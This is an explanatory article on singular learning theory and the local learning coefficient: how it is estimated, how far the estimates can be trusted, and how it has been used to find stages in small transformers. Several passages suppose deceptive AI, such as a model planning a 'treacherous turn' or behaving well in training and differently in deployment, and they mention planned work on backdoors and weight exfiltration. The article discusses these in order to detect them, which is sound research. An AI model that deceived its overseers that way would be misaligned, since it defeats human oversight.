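# What AI safety researchers have done with singular learning theory tools

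## What the tools measure and what they were meant to do for safety

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, whose parameters the data do not fix uniquely. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over about two decades. In 2023, researchers around Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed using the theory to build tools for measuring neural networks and applying those tools to AI safety. Timaeus, a research organisation that started in October of that year, took on much of the experimental work. The researchers hoped the tools would reveal dangerous structure inside a network as it formed, early enough to intervene. Most of the tools are based on one number, the local learning coefficient (LLC).

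### Why a neural network is a singular model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network predicts the training data. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of data to find which direction lowers the loss, then moves the parameters a little that way. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

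Nobody can read a trained network's parameters the way a programmer reads code, but researchers have found circuits in trained networks. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as continuing a phrase by looking up how it continued earlier in the text. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that searches for circuits, aims to specify completely what a network computes, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

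Much of classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different models. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) split this assumption into two conditions in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The map from parameters to probability distributions must be one-to-one, and the Fisher information must be positive in every direction at every parameter value. The Fisher information measures, to second order, how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's predictions. A model that meets both conditions is regular, and any other is singular.

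Neural networks are singular, and a single neuron is enough to see it. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Double everything that feeds into such a neuron, halve the weights that lead out of it, and the network computes exactly what it did before. Murfet told Filan (2024), in episode *31* of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that this scaling symmetry is the boring part, since every network with the same architecture has it. What interests him is degeneracy that differs from one solution to another. (Degeneracy is the extent to which parameters near a trained solution can change without raising the loss.)

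Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, gives the example of a dead neuron in his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025). If the input to a ReLU neuron never rises above its threshold, the neuron always outputs zero, and the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing the loss. A network that has learned to do without a neuron therefore has extra free directions in parameter space, so the geometry of the loss reflects something about the network's computation. The research programme depends on the hypothesis that this holds generally, so that a researcher could infer the algorithm from the geometry.

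### The local learning coefficient

Take a trained solution at a local minimum of the loss and choose a small tolerance ε. Now collect all the nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. They fill a certain volume V(ε), and as the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume. The LLC, written λ, gives the rate. Lau and colleagues adapted a theorem of Watanabe's to the neighbourhood of a single solution:

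$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

Here c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume shrinks like ε to the power λ.

In a model with one parameter, w, and loss w², a tolerance of 0.01 allows w to range from −0.1 to 0.1, an interval of length 0.2. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold, to 0.0001, shrinks the interval tenfold, to 0.02. Ten is the square root of a hundred, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the same tightening shrinks the interval from about 0.63 to 0.20, a factor of about 3.2. That is the fourth root of a hundred, so λ is 1/4. The w⁴ minimum is more degenerate because it allows a wider range of w at both tolerances, and its lower LLC reflects this.

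Making a basin steeper by a constant factor doesn't change λ. With a loss of 100w², the interval where the loss stays within a given tolerance is ten times shorter than with w², but it shrinks at the same rate as the tolerance falls, so λ is still 1/2. Talks and diagrams often present a low LLC as a "broad basin", which is a fair first picture, though Hoogland himself warns that it can mislead.

With more parameters, the LLC starts to resemble a parameter count. In Murfet's example, if the loss is a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten parameters, the LLC is 10/2, or 5. If only eight of the ten parameters contribute, the other two can change without affecting the loss, and the LLC is 4. In a regular model with d parameters the LLC is always d/2, so it adds nothing to the ordinary parameter count. In a singular model it can be far lower. For the two-parameter loss w₁²w₂⁴, Lau and colleagues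 give 1/4, where a regular model would have 1. The LLC can therefore be read as half the effective number of parameters, though this is not exact. Lau and colleagues also describe it in terms of information, as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when the permitted error, already small, is halved.

The LLC also depends on the data, and later tools make use of this. The same weights can have one LLC on English prose and another on computer code, because changing the text changes the loss surface. Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near a checkpoint and recording how far the loss rises.

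Why should this exponent, of all possible measures of complexity, matter for learning? The answer comes from Bayesian statistics, where learning means assigning a probability to every parameter setting and revising the probabilities as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region of parameter space depends on its free energy, which to leading order is

$$F_n \approx n L_n + \lambda \log n$$

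where L_n is the average loss of the best solution in the region. The lower the free energy, the more probability the region gets. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so accuracy wins in the end. Before that, a simpler and less accurate solution can come out ahead.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an argument about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. It considers a simple but misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one that fits the training data slightly better. The simple solution has more probability as long as n/log n is smaller than the gap in LLC divided by the gap in loss, where n is the number of training examples. With illustrative gaps of 5 in LLC and 0.01 in loss, Bayesian learning favours the misaligned solution below about 4,200 examples, even though the aligned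 one fits the full data better.

The formula describes Bayesian learning in the limit of many examples, but engineers train networks with SGD. Murfet told Filan that carrying predictions over from one to the other is "not a theoretically justified step". The formula also leaves out smaller terms that could matter at any actual sample size. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether the LLC tracks anything real in a trained network, and that was the aim of most of the early work.

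### The plan of 2023

When the balance tips, the Bayesian probability can jump from one kind of solution to a very different one. SLT calls this jump a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or boiling. Machine-learning researchers already used the term for abrupt changes during ordinary training. The founding post of July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, conjectured that most of these changes were also phase transitions in SLT's sense, and based a research agenda on that conjecture. Developmental interpretability would study a network's internal structure through the changes it undergoes during training.

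In its modest form, the agenda aimed to detect when a network's structure changes, localise the change to a subset of the weights, and work out how the new piece fits with what is already there. People using other interpretability tools or running safety evaluations would then know when and where to look. The more ambitious aim was that developers who detected a transition could ideally "prevent the formation of misaligned values or dangerous capabilities (like deceptiveness) or abort training". Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an outside summary, describes a similar theory of change, in which the benefit is early intervention against deceptiveness.

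The ambitious version needs much more than an LLC. Researchers can use a single number for a whole model to detect that something has changed, but not to tell whether the change is deception or something harmless, such as better punctuation. For that, someone has to interpret the new structure while there is still time to stop the run. The 2023 post left most of this work to mechanistic interpretability and to finer measurement tools that did not yet exist.

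The paper also lists other ways the approach could fail. Only a small share of the important structure might form in transitions, while the rest forms gradually. Transitions might be too frequent for anyone to sort through. A single transition might involve most of the network, so isolating it would not make the network easier to interpret. Researchers might also understand each piece on its own but be unable to combine the pieces into an account of the model.

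The timetable was short. The post allowed six months for sanity checks on small models. A 2023 grant application on Manifund, a funding site, predicted "concrete new techniques for AI alignment within the next two years", or by 2025.

The sanity checks led Timaeus to start using the term "developmental stages". In February 2024 the group reported changes in two small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that looked consistent with SLT's transitions but were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps. The speed matters because a sudden jump makes a natural alarm, whereas someone watching a gradual stage has to decide where it begins, and may only be able to do so once it is over.

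At the end of 2024, Hoogland still described detecting deception as a distant goal. In episode *38.2* of AXRP (Filan, 2024), he said he hoped that better theory and tools would "someday" solve problems like detecting a model's plan for a "treacherous turn", in which the model behaves well until it is in a position to misbehave.

### From watching training to choosing the data

In early 2025 the emphasis moved from detecting transitions to understanding how training data affect models. *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper, begins by observing that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Developers choose the data and see the resulting behaviour, but nobody can explain in much detail how the data produce it.

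The paper uses the "S4 correspondence", an idea it credits to earlier work by George Wang and colleagues, to explain how training data shapes a model's behaviour. The name refers to four kinds of structure, linked in a chain. Patterns in the training data and the model's architecture together determine the loss landscape, which is the shape of the loss over all possible parameters. The landscape and the optimiser determine the learning dynamics, the path that training follows. That path determines which algorithms the finished model contains, and those algorithms determine how it behaves on inputs unlike the ones it trained on.

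If the chain holds, researchers could use it in two ways. They could infer a model's algorithms from the geometry of its loss, which is interpretability, or choose training data to produce particular structure in a model, which the paper calls patterning. Both require working backwards along part of the chain, which is harder than establishing that it runs forwards. Two models can reach the same loss with different algorithms. They can also behave identically throughout training but differently in deployment, as in Hoogland's example of a deceptive model and an aligned one.

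Murfet cares about data because he worries that networks may encode some patterns much more deeply than others. He suspects that they encode patterns such as arithmetic deeply because those patterns explain many things in the world. The good conduct that developers add late in training may be encoded much less deeply. If so, a change of circumstances could break the conduct and leave the competence intact. He told Filan in 2024 that the explanation of how SLT might help with this did not yet have much support.

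Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that such a theory is unnecessary because trial and error has served machine learning well so far. They respond by comparing machine learning to steam engines. Tinkering was good enough until engineers raised boiler pressures so high that boilers exploded, and safety then came to depend on thermodynamics. The analogy is a reasonable argument for wanting a theory, but it doesn't favour SLT over any other candidate. They also consider the objection that this kind of understanding is out of reach, and concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be unattainable.

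### The dated promises of early 2025

On 20 February 2025 Timaeus published a review of its year, "Timaeus in 2024", with commitments specific enough to check. Two were projects with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, and both were due by April 2025:

- "Singular psychometrics" was to use SLT to tell whether a model had earned its score on a test by memorising or by generalising.
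- The weight exfiltration project was to look for theoretical limits on how far a model can be compressed, and to work out what they imply for the theft of model weights. The smaller the file, the easier it is to smuggle out.

In its 2024 funding application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus had already scheduled work on deceptive alignment and backdoors for the same spring. According to the application's August 2026 update, singular psychometrics was never published.

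Timaeus's broader commitment concerned models in actual use. It listed projects to measure how robust alignment training is and to predict how vulnerable a model would be to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards), malicious fine-tuning and inserted backdoors. It aimed to show "concrete safety improvements" in the leading models of the day within six to twelve months, that is, between August 2025 and February 2026. For the rest of 2025, it expected measurements on models with tens or possibly hundreds of billions of parameters, and new techniques for finding circuits. It put better methods of alignment training at least two years away.

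In the same review, the group claimed to have verified basic predictions of SLT in small models and to have run the tools on models with billions of parameters. They left open whether any of this would "materialize in a positive difference for safety".

### What counts as use

It helps to separate three levels of use, so that a tool isn't called "used" on thin evidence. At the lowest level, a tool's makers test it themselves, as Lau and colleagues did when they ran their LLC estimator on deep linear networks, which are simple enough for theorists to know the right answer. At the next level, researchers with no stake in the tool use it to answer their own questions. At the highest level, its measurements inform a decision about a deployed model, such as whether to restrict, retrain or withdraw it.

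Timaeus was aiming for the highest level. Hoogland told Filan that the group's outreach was meant to let it eventually hand techniques to AI laboratories, policymakers and other decision-makers. The 2023 ideal of aborting a training run would require at least as much confidence, since a developer would have to trust the reading enough to discard an expensive model that had not yet done anything wrong.

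## How the local learning coefficient is estimated, and how far to trust it

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from the average rise in loss when the parameters move a short way from a trained solution. Around a highly degenerate solution, many of these moves leave the loss unchanged, so the average rise is small.

A short calculation connects this rise to the LLC. Suppose the volume of nearby parameters with excess loss below x grows like x to the power λ, where λ is the LLC. If we draw parameters at random from that neighbourhood, weighting each one by exp(−nβx), where x is its excess loss, high-loss parameters become rare and the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Multiplying this average by nβ gives λ. For the loss w², the average is 1/(2nβ), so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, it is 1/(4nβ), so λ is 1/4. Both values agree with the volume calculation.

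### From a checkpoint to a number

The procedure starts from a checkpoint w\* and defines a probability distribution over parameters, the localized posterior, which favours low loss and stays near w\*:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

L_n(w) is the average loss on n training examples. The inverse temperature β controls how sharply the distribution's density falls as loss rises, and Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n. Watanabe had shown that at this temperature the average of nL_n over the distribution matches the free energy in its two leading terms. Subtracting the loss term from that average and dividing by log n gives the LLC.

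The localization strength γ sets how strongly samples are pulled toward the checkpoint. In a direction that has no effect on the loss, only this pull limits the samples, and they spread with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 1 when γ is 1 and 0.1 when γ is 100. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), γ should be chosen so that the sampled region is large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but leaves out neighbouring minima. The choice affects the estimate. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the theoretical LLC, because a region's coefficient is the smallest one found anywhere inside it.

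Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the samples. It resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting at w\*, each step moves the parameters by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{s}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{s}\,\xi$$

Here s is the step size, ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a random mini-batch of m examples, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the parameters towards lower loss, the spring pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. A run of such steps is a chain. The user discards the early part, called the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing to its typical level, and keeps the remaining draws. The estimate compares the average loss of those draws, L_draws, with the loss at the checkpoint, L_checkpoint:

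$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,(L_{\text{draws}} - L_{\text{checkpoint}})$$

Lau and colleagues save computation by averaging the mini-batch losses already computed while running the chain, instead of evaluating the full dataset at every draw.

With a dataset of 1,000,000 examples, ln n is about 13.8, so β, its reciprocal, is about 0.072 and the multiplier nβ is about 72,400. If the checkpoint has a loss of 1.500 and the draws average 1.502, the LLC estimate is 0.002 × 72,400, or about 145. An error of 0.001 in that average would be too small to see on a training curve, but it would change the estimate by about 72, half its value.

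Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, restate a theorem of Watanabe's under which the estimator becomes unbiased as n grows, if the draws come from a bounded region. The theorem doesn't cover the estimator used in practice, which keeps the draws close with a spring-like penalty of strength γ instead of a hard boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two versions agree for suitable values of γ, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

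### Tests against known values

For most networks, nobody knows the true LLC. The main exception is the deep linear network, a stack of matrices with no nonlinear function between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss surface is highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for its learning coefficient.

Lau and colleagues built random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. They report results for 545 of them, 54 in the largest class and 93 to 100 in each of the others. The chains ran for 10,000 steps on the two smallest classes and 50,000 on the others. The estimates tracked the theoretical values across the whole range, both at constructed solutions and at solutions that SGD had found. Some runs failed because their chains diverged numerically.

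Furman and Lau, two of the method's developers, wrote in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) that earlier results had not made clear whether the estimator was accurate, particularly for large networks. They produced the evidence above in response, by plotting estimated coefficients against true ones.

Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the best solutions of a network, but Lau and colleagues measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one. As Hitchcock and Hoogland observe, the reference value was therefore only a lower bound on the right answer. For their own benchmark, they construct solutions whose exact LLC they can calculate. For the most degenerate solutions, they use Aoyagi's formula, on networks of 100,000 to 100 million parameters. For more typical solutions, they have to solve a long series of integer optimisation problems, which limits them to networks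 of about 10,000 parameters.

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran plain SGLD and four variants on 100 problems per setting, using a single chain of 50,000 steps and discarding the first 90%. Every sampler had an average error of about zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive variants, which scale each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, gave the best results on large networks. They recommend one of these, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and gave less variable estimates.

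Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Both validation papers plot the estimation errors instead of tabulating them, so neither gives a margin of error that a user could apply to a new estimate.

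Deep linear networks are also an easier test than they look, because their LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In general, this half is only an upper bound. The loss w⁴ has one such direction, so the bound is 1/2, but its LLC is 1/4 because the loss is flatter than a quadratic near its minimum. The benchmark doesn't test this extra flatness, which nonlinear networks may well have. Lau and colleagues also checked a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, where SGLD agreed with a slower and more exact sampler on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. That agreement supports the sampling but can't confirm the estimated LLC, because the true value was unknown.

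Theory also does not explain why the method works as well as it does. The standard proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly with the size of the parameters. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails whenever N is greater than 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

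### How many draws, and at what cost

One SGLD step costs roughly as much as one training step, so the price of an estimate depends on the number of steps and chains. Lau and colleagues used very different amounts for different models:

| Model | Sampling for one estimate | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network, 100 million parameters | 50,000 steps, last 5,000 kept | 1 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | 3,000 steps, last 300 kept | 1 |
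| Digit classifier, 1.9 million parameters | 4 chains of 400 steps | 100 |
| Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million parameters | 20 chains of 200 draws | 100 |

Estimating the LLC once at the end of training takes little compute, but tracking it throughout training takes much more. In one ResNet18 experiment, Lau and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps and estimated the LLC every 1,000. The estimates took about 90,000 sampling steps in total, each with a batch four times the size of a training batch, so they required processing roughly twelve times as much data as the training did. Hitchcock and Hoogland report that a four-layer transformer took about an hour to train on a TPUv4, a Google chip for machine learning, and that tracking the LLC of a single attention head over training took another 15 minutes for each choice of sampler and step size.

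Timaeus was much more optimistic about scale in its review of 2024. It reported that for large models, a few hundred samples spread over a handful of chains often give consistent measurements, and that the number of samples needed grows far more slowly than the number of parameters. It acknowledged that sampling takes more memory than training, but judged the extra memory manageable and said that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

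The review gives no data for the claim about draws. The nearest published support comes from the two small networks at the bottom of the table. The transformer's estimates were very stable over ten training runs, though each used 4,000 draws in total, and the digit classifier's estimates varied little over 80 runs. These results show that the estimates are consistent, as Timaeus claimed, but not that they are accurate, because chains that all stop too early will all give the same low number. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in a chain's loss can mean a significant underestimate. Where researchers could check accuracy at 100 million parameters, they ran 50,000 steps and discarded most of them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, counts it as a disadvantage that SGLD-based estimators need "many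 epochs" (passes through the training data) to settle.

A few hundred draws may be enough to detect that a large model has changed between two checkpoints, but the published evidence doesn't show that they are enough to measure its LLC.

### How estimates go wrong

The step size causes the most trouble. If it is too small, the chain never reaches its typical loss and the estimate comes out low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. The right value also changes with the model. In the deep linear networks, it had to fall from 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the smallest class to 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the largest.

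Lau and colleagues recommend a diagnostic borrowed from a more careful sampler, which accepts or rejects each step with a probability that reflects its numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but a user can still calculate the probability on, say, one step in twenty, and should aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their appendix advises a larger step size when the average falls below this range. This looks like a slip, since by their own account a low value signals too much numerical error, and the remedy for that is a smaller step.)

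Some samplers make a bad setting easier to spot than others. When the step size is too large, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD returns invalid numbers or estimates far above d/2, the largest value theory allows for a model with d parameters. Plain SGLD can instead return a wrong but plausible estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the more obvious failures a practical advantage, because users of real networks have no true value to check estimates against.

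Checkpoints taken partway through training are a deeper problem. The formula assumes that w\* is a local minimum, and a network that is still learning hasn't reached one. The chain can then drift to parameters with lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative and so impossible to interpret as half an effective parameter count. The estimate can also turn negative at a true local minimum if the chain moves into a nearby basin with lower loss.

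Smaller steps or shorter chains keep the sampler near the checkpoint but may leave the neighbourhood unexplored. Raising γ, which strengthens the pull back towards the checkpoint, has the same effect, but if γ is too large, the pull outweighs the loss and the draws reflect the pull instead of the network. For troublesome cases, Lau and colleagues suggest values of γ between 1 and 10, with smaller steps and longer chains. In the ResNet18 experiments, they removed negative and divergent runs by hand, and report that there were too few to change the curves. Staying near the checkpoint in parameter space also doesn't guarantee that the network keeps behaving the same way. In a one-billion-parameter model, standard chains left the region in which the model's predictions are preserved.

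For these reasons, researchers mostly rely on comparisons. Lau and colleagues say their ResNet18 estimates cannot be calibrated, and they interpret the differences between models measured with identical settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested such comparisons directly by counting how often a sampler put pairs of solutions in the right order. The adaptive samplers again did well over the widest range of step sizes, at least in the larger networks.

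Using identical settings doesn't remove every bias, though. Plain SGLD underestimates the coefficient at highly degenerate solutions but is about right at typical ones, so it can exaggerate the difference between them. Comparisons over training can have the same problem if the network's degeneracy changes, which is usually what the researcher wants to measure. A large change that persists across several step sizes and values of γ is decent evidence that something happened during training, but a small change at a single setting is weak evidence.

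### Removing the noise

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, addresses the baseline, which is the checkpoint loss that the standard formula subtracts. Under the weighting described at the start of this section, the excess loss has a mean of λ/(nβ) and a variance of λ/(nβ)². A user can therefore estimate λ by multiplying the variance of the losses along the chain by (nβ)², without subtracting a baseline. Toru Imai proposed this method in 2019.

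Mini-batch losses vary even when the parameters are fixed, and the squared multiplier greatly magnifies this noise. Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several fresh mini-batches at each retained draw. The variation among those losses shows how much of the overall spread is noise, and the estimator subtracts that share.

For the loss w², where the true coefficient is 1/2, the uncorrected variance gave an estimate of 6.83 with a multiplier of 10,000. The added noise contributed 6.25 of that. Subtracting it left 0.58, close to the 0.55 that theory predicts for a chain with that step size.

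Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and measured them throughout training. The averages at three points were:

| Epoch | Standard estimate | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. In all five networks, the corrected variance rises between epochs 40 and 100 while the uncorrected variance falls, so a researcher looking for a turning point in training would have missed this one without the correction.

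The first row is more worrying for anyone who measures early training. The standard estimate is far below zero, and from epoch 1 to epoch 40 it rises while the corrected variance falls. Cai's analysis of a loss that is a tilted plane, with no minimum, helps explain the conflict. In that case, the standard formula gives a negative number and the variance gives a positive number of the same size. Both depend on the steepness of the slope and the strength of the spring, so neither is an LLC.

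Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic tied to a chosen radius. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and radius, but its average size ranged from 5.5 to 101 depending on the radius, and it disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss. The correction replaces the baseline and one source of noise, but it requires extra loss evaluations and doesn't fix errors in the sampling itself. So far the evidence from neural networks comes from one small architecture on one dataset.

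### A ceiling from theory

Researchers can also catch a bad estimate by comparing it with an upper bound on the true value. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derives such a bound for networks with an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. The bound is half the rank of the Fisher information matrix plus a term for the hidden units that the task doesn't need. The rank is the number of independent parameter directions that change the predictions at first order.

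Kurumadani explains the added term as a shopping problem. The spare units' input weights are the budget, their output weights set the demand, and the goods are terms in the expansion of the network's function. Higher-order terms cost more. The added term is half the number of items the budget can buy, counting fractions of items.

For example, take a network with one input, one output and three hidden units with the smooth "swish" activation, learning a function that needs only one unit. It has six weights, so a regular model of that size would have an LLC of 3. Consider the solution where the two spare units have all their weights at zero. The needed unit has a Fisher rank of 2, which adds 1 to the bound. The spare units have a budget of 2 and a demand of 2. The first item uses 1 of the budget and the second needs 2, so the budget covers one and a half items, which adds half of that, 0.75.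 The LLC at this solution is therefore at most 1.75, and any estimate well above that must be wrong.

With a single input, Kurumadani's bound matches the exact values known from earlier work. With two or more inputs it can be too high, as it is in some linear cases. It also assumes that the network can represent the true function exactly and that the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU. Researchers can't use it to check an estimate for a language model, but for now they can use it to test their samplers on more small nonlinear networks, beyond the deep linear case.

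### Cheaper measures

The usual alternatives to the LLC are older measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The Hessian's trace is the sum of these curvatures, and its rank is the number of directions in which the loss curves at all. Both can be computed without a sampling chain. In a regular model, half the rank equals the LLC.

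The LLC and Hessian-based measures disagree where the loss is flatter than a parabola. For example, the two-parameter losses u²v² and u²v⁴ both have second derivatives of zero at the point where both parameters are zero, so the Hessian has trace 0 and rank 0 for each. By these measures, the two solutions are identical and have no effective parameters, but the LLC is 1/2 for u²v² and 1/4 for u²v⁴.

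The trace can also change when the network's function does not. For instance, rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU neuron changes the curvature of the loss but not the function. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of parameters such as this one do not affect the LLC.

They argue against the Hessian with theory and small examples like these, which show that the measures can differ. Only experiments can show how often the measures differ in trained networks by more than the error of an SGLD estimate. An estimator that gives values that are too low at the most degenerate solutions loses part of its theoretical advantage in the cases where the Hessian is least informative.

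*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates the volume of the low-loss region around a network, whereas the LLC measures only how fast that volume shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. The paper reports reasonable estimates from a small number of samples. Its method can also define the region by how much the network's predictions change instead of by the loss, so the checkpoint need not be a minimum and the method needs no term that pulls samples back toward it.

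## Detecting stages of training

Researchers learn little from a single LLC estimate, but a curve of estimates from one training run can show when a network's complexity started and stopped changing. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used such curves to divide the training of two small transformers into stages, then looked for what the networks had learned in each. Timaeus's term "developmental stages" comes from this February 2024 work.

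### From a curve to a set of stages

Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levels off, so each stage is a rise or fall between two pauses. They base this on the phase transitions that the free energy formula predicts, in which the LLC holds steady while one solution dominates and then jumps. They expect larger networks to change more gradually, with only brief pauses between changes.

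They estimate the LLC at many checkpoints to get the curve. They reset the random seed each time so that every estimate uses the same batches of data and the same injected noise, which makes the curve smoother. They then fit a Gaussian process (a flexible smooth curve) to the estimates and compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. The slope passes through zero at a peak or a trough, and they mark that checkpoint as a boundary between stages. The slope may never reach zero at a shoulder, where the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, so they accept the flattest point as a boundary if its slope is within a chosen tolerance of zero.

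Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance. The time scale makes no difference at a peak or a trough, because the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so both are zero at the same step. It does matter at a shoulder, because the factor of t exaggerates late slopes relative to early ones. A late shoulder therefore needs a smaller slope per step than an early one to count as a boundary. Once someone has made these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement.

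The curve shows only when each stage starts and ends. To find out what formed during a stage, the researchers test the network's behaviour and its internal parts at the same checkpoints and look for changes that line up with the stages.

These measurements can take far more compute than training. One of the two networks took about 6 GPU-hours to train and about 200 to measure. For repeat runs, the researchers used fewer chains, which cut the measuring to about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 hours for training.

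### A small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with 3,355,016 parameters for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. It lacked the feed-forward layers of ordinary language models. The researchers chose this design because Olsson and colleagues (2022) had studied it and found that such models form an induction circuit.

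The circuit needs two kinds of head. A previous-token head in the first layer records which token came just before each token. An induction head in the second layer uses those records to find an earlier appearance of the current token, and predicts that the same continuation will follow. For instance, during the relevant stages, Hoogland and colleagues' model got better at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance in the opening of the first Harry Potter book.

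The LLC curve divided the run into five stages:

| Training steps | What the researchers found forming | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone | Predictions come closest to the pair frequencies in the training text |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position | Lower loss on common sequences than on other text; removing position information starts to hurt |
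| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attend more to the preceding token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads look back to earlier occurrences; the model gains more from long contexts |
| 17,000–50,000 | Nothing identified | None |

Around step 900, the network's loss was within 0.3 nats (a unit of information) of the lowest loss possible for a model that uses only bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Setting the position information to zero made almost no difference to the loss before this stage boundary, but the losses with and without position information diverged after it. The test for induction heads used sequences of random tokens, in which the only cue to where an induction head should attend was the repetition of a token.

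The test loss doesn't clearly show the four boundaries found in the LLC curve. It has a noticeable bump after the stage from 6,500 to 8,500 steps, so someone watching only the loss would probably have seen one event.

Hoogland and colleagues write that the stages and structures "roughly coincided". The heads of the future induction circuit had begun to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in the network's outputs or attention patterns, so the circuit formed over three stages. The researchers also suspect that cutting their tokenizer from 50,000 tokens to 5,000 made the first plateau more prominent, because a smaller vocabulary makes each pair of tokens more frequent. They didn't check how many matches they would have found with randomly placed stage boundaries. Some would have occurred by chance, because they used many measures of a constantly changing network.

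A one-layer version of the model complicates the match further. Like the two-layer model, it came closest to the pair frequencies at step 900, but step 900 was its second boundary. Its LLC had already peaked around step 400 and then fallen, and Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why. So a researcher can't assume that the second stage means the same thing in different architectures.

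### Stages in which the LLC falls

The second network had 51,717 parameters and was trained on a synthetic task, in-context linear regression. Each sequence has its own hidden rule, a set of four weights that turns four input numbers into one noisy output. The network sees up to eight inputs, with the outputs for all but the last, and has to predict the missing one. Since the rule is different for each sequence, the network can't memorise it and has to infer it from the examples.

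In about the first 1,000 of 500,000 training steps, the network learned to predict roughly zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. It learned to use the examples between then and step 40,000. The LLC fell substantially during the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage.

The two stages in which the LLC falls are the most interesting for safety. During them, the network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse at inferring the rule when the inputs were unusually large. Many of the weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale activations, shrank to almost zero. As a result, the network computed its answer from a few dimensions, and many other parameters stopped affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC.

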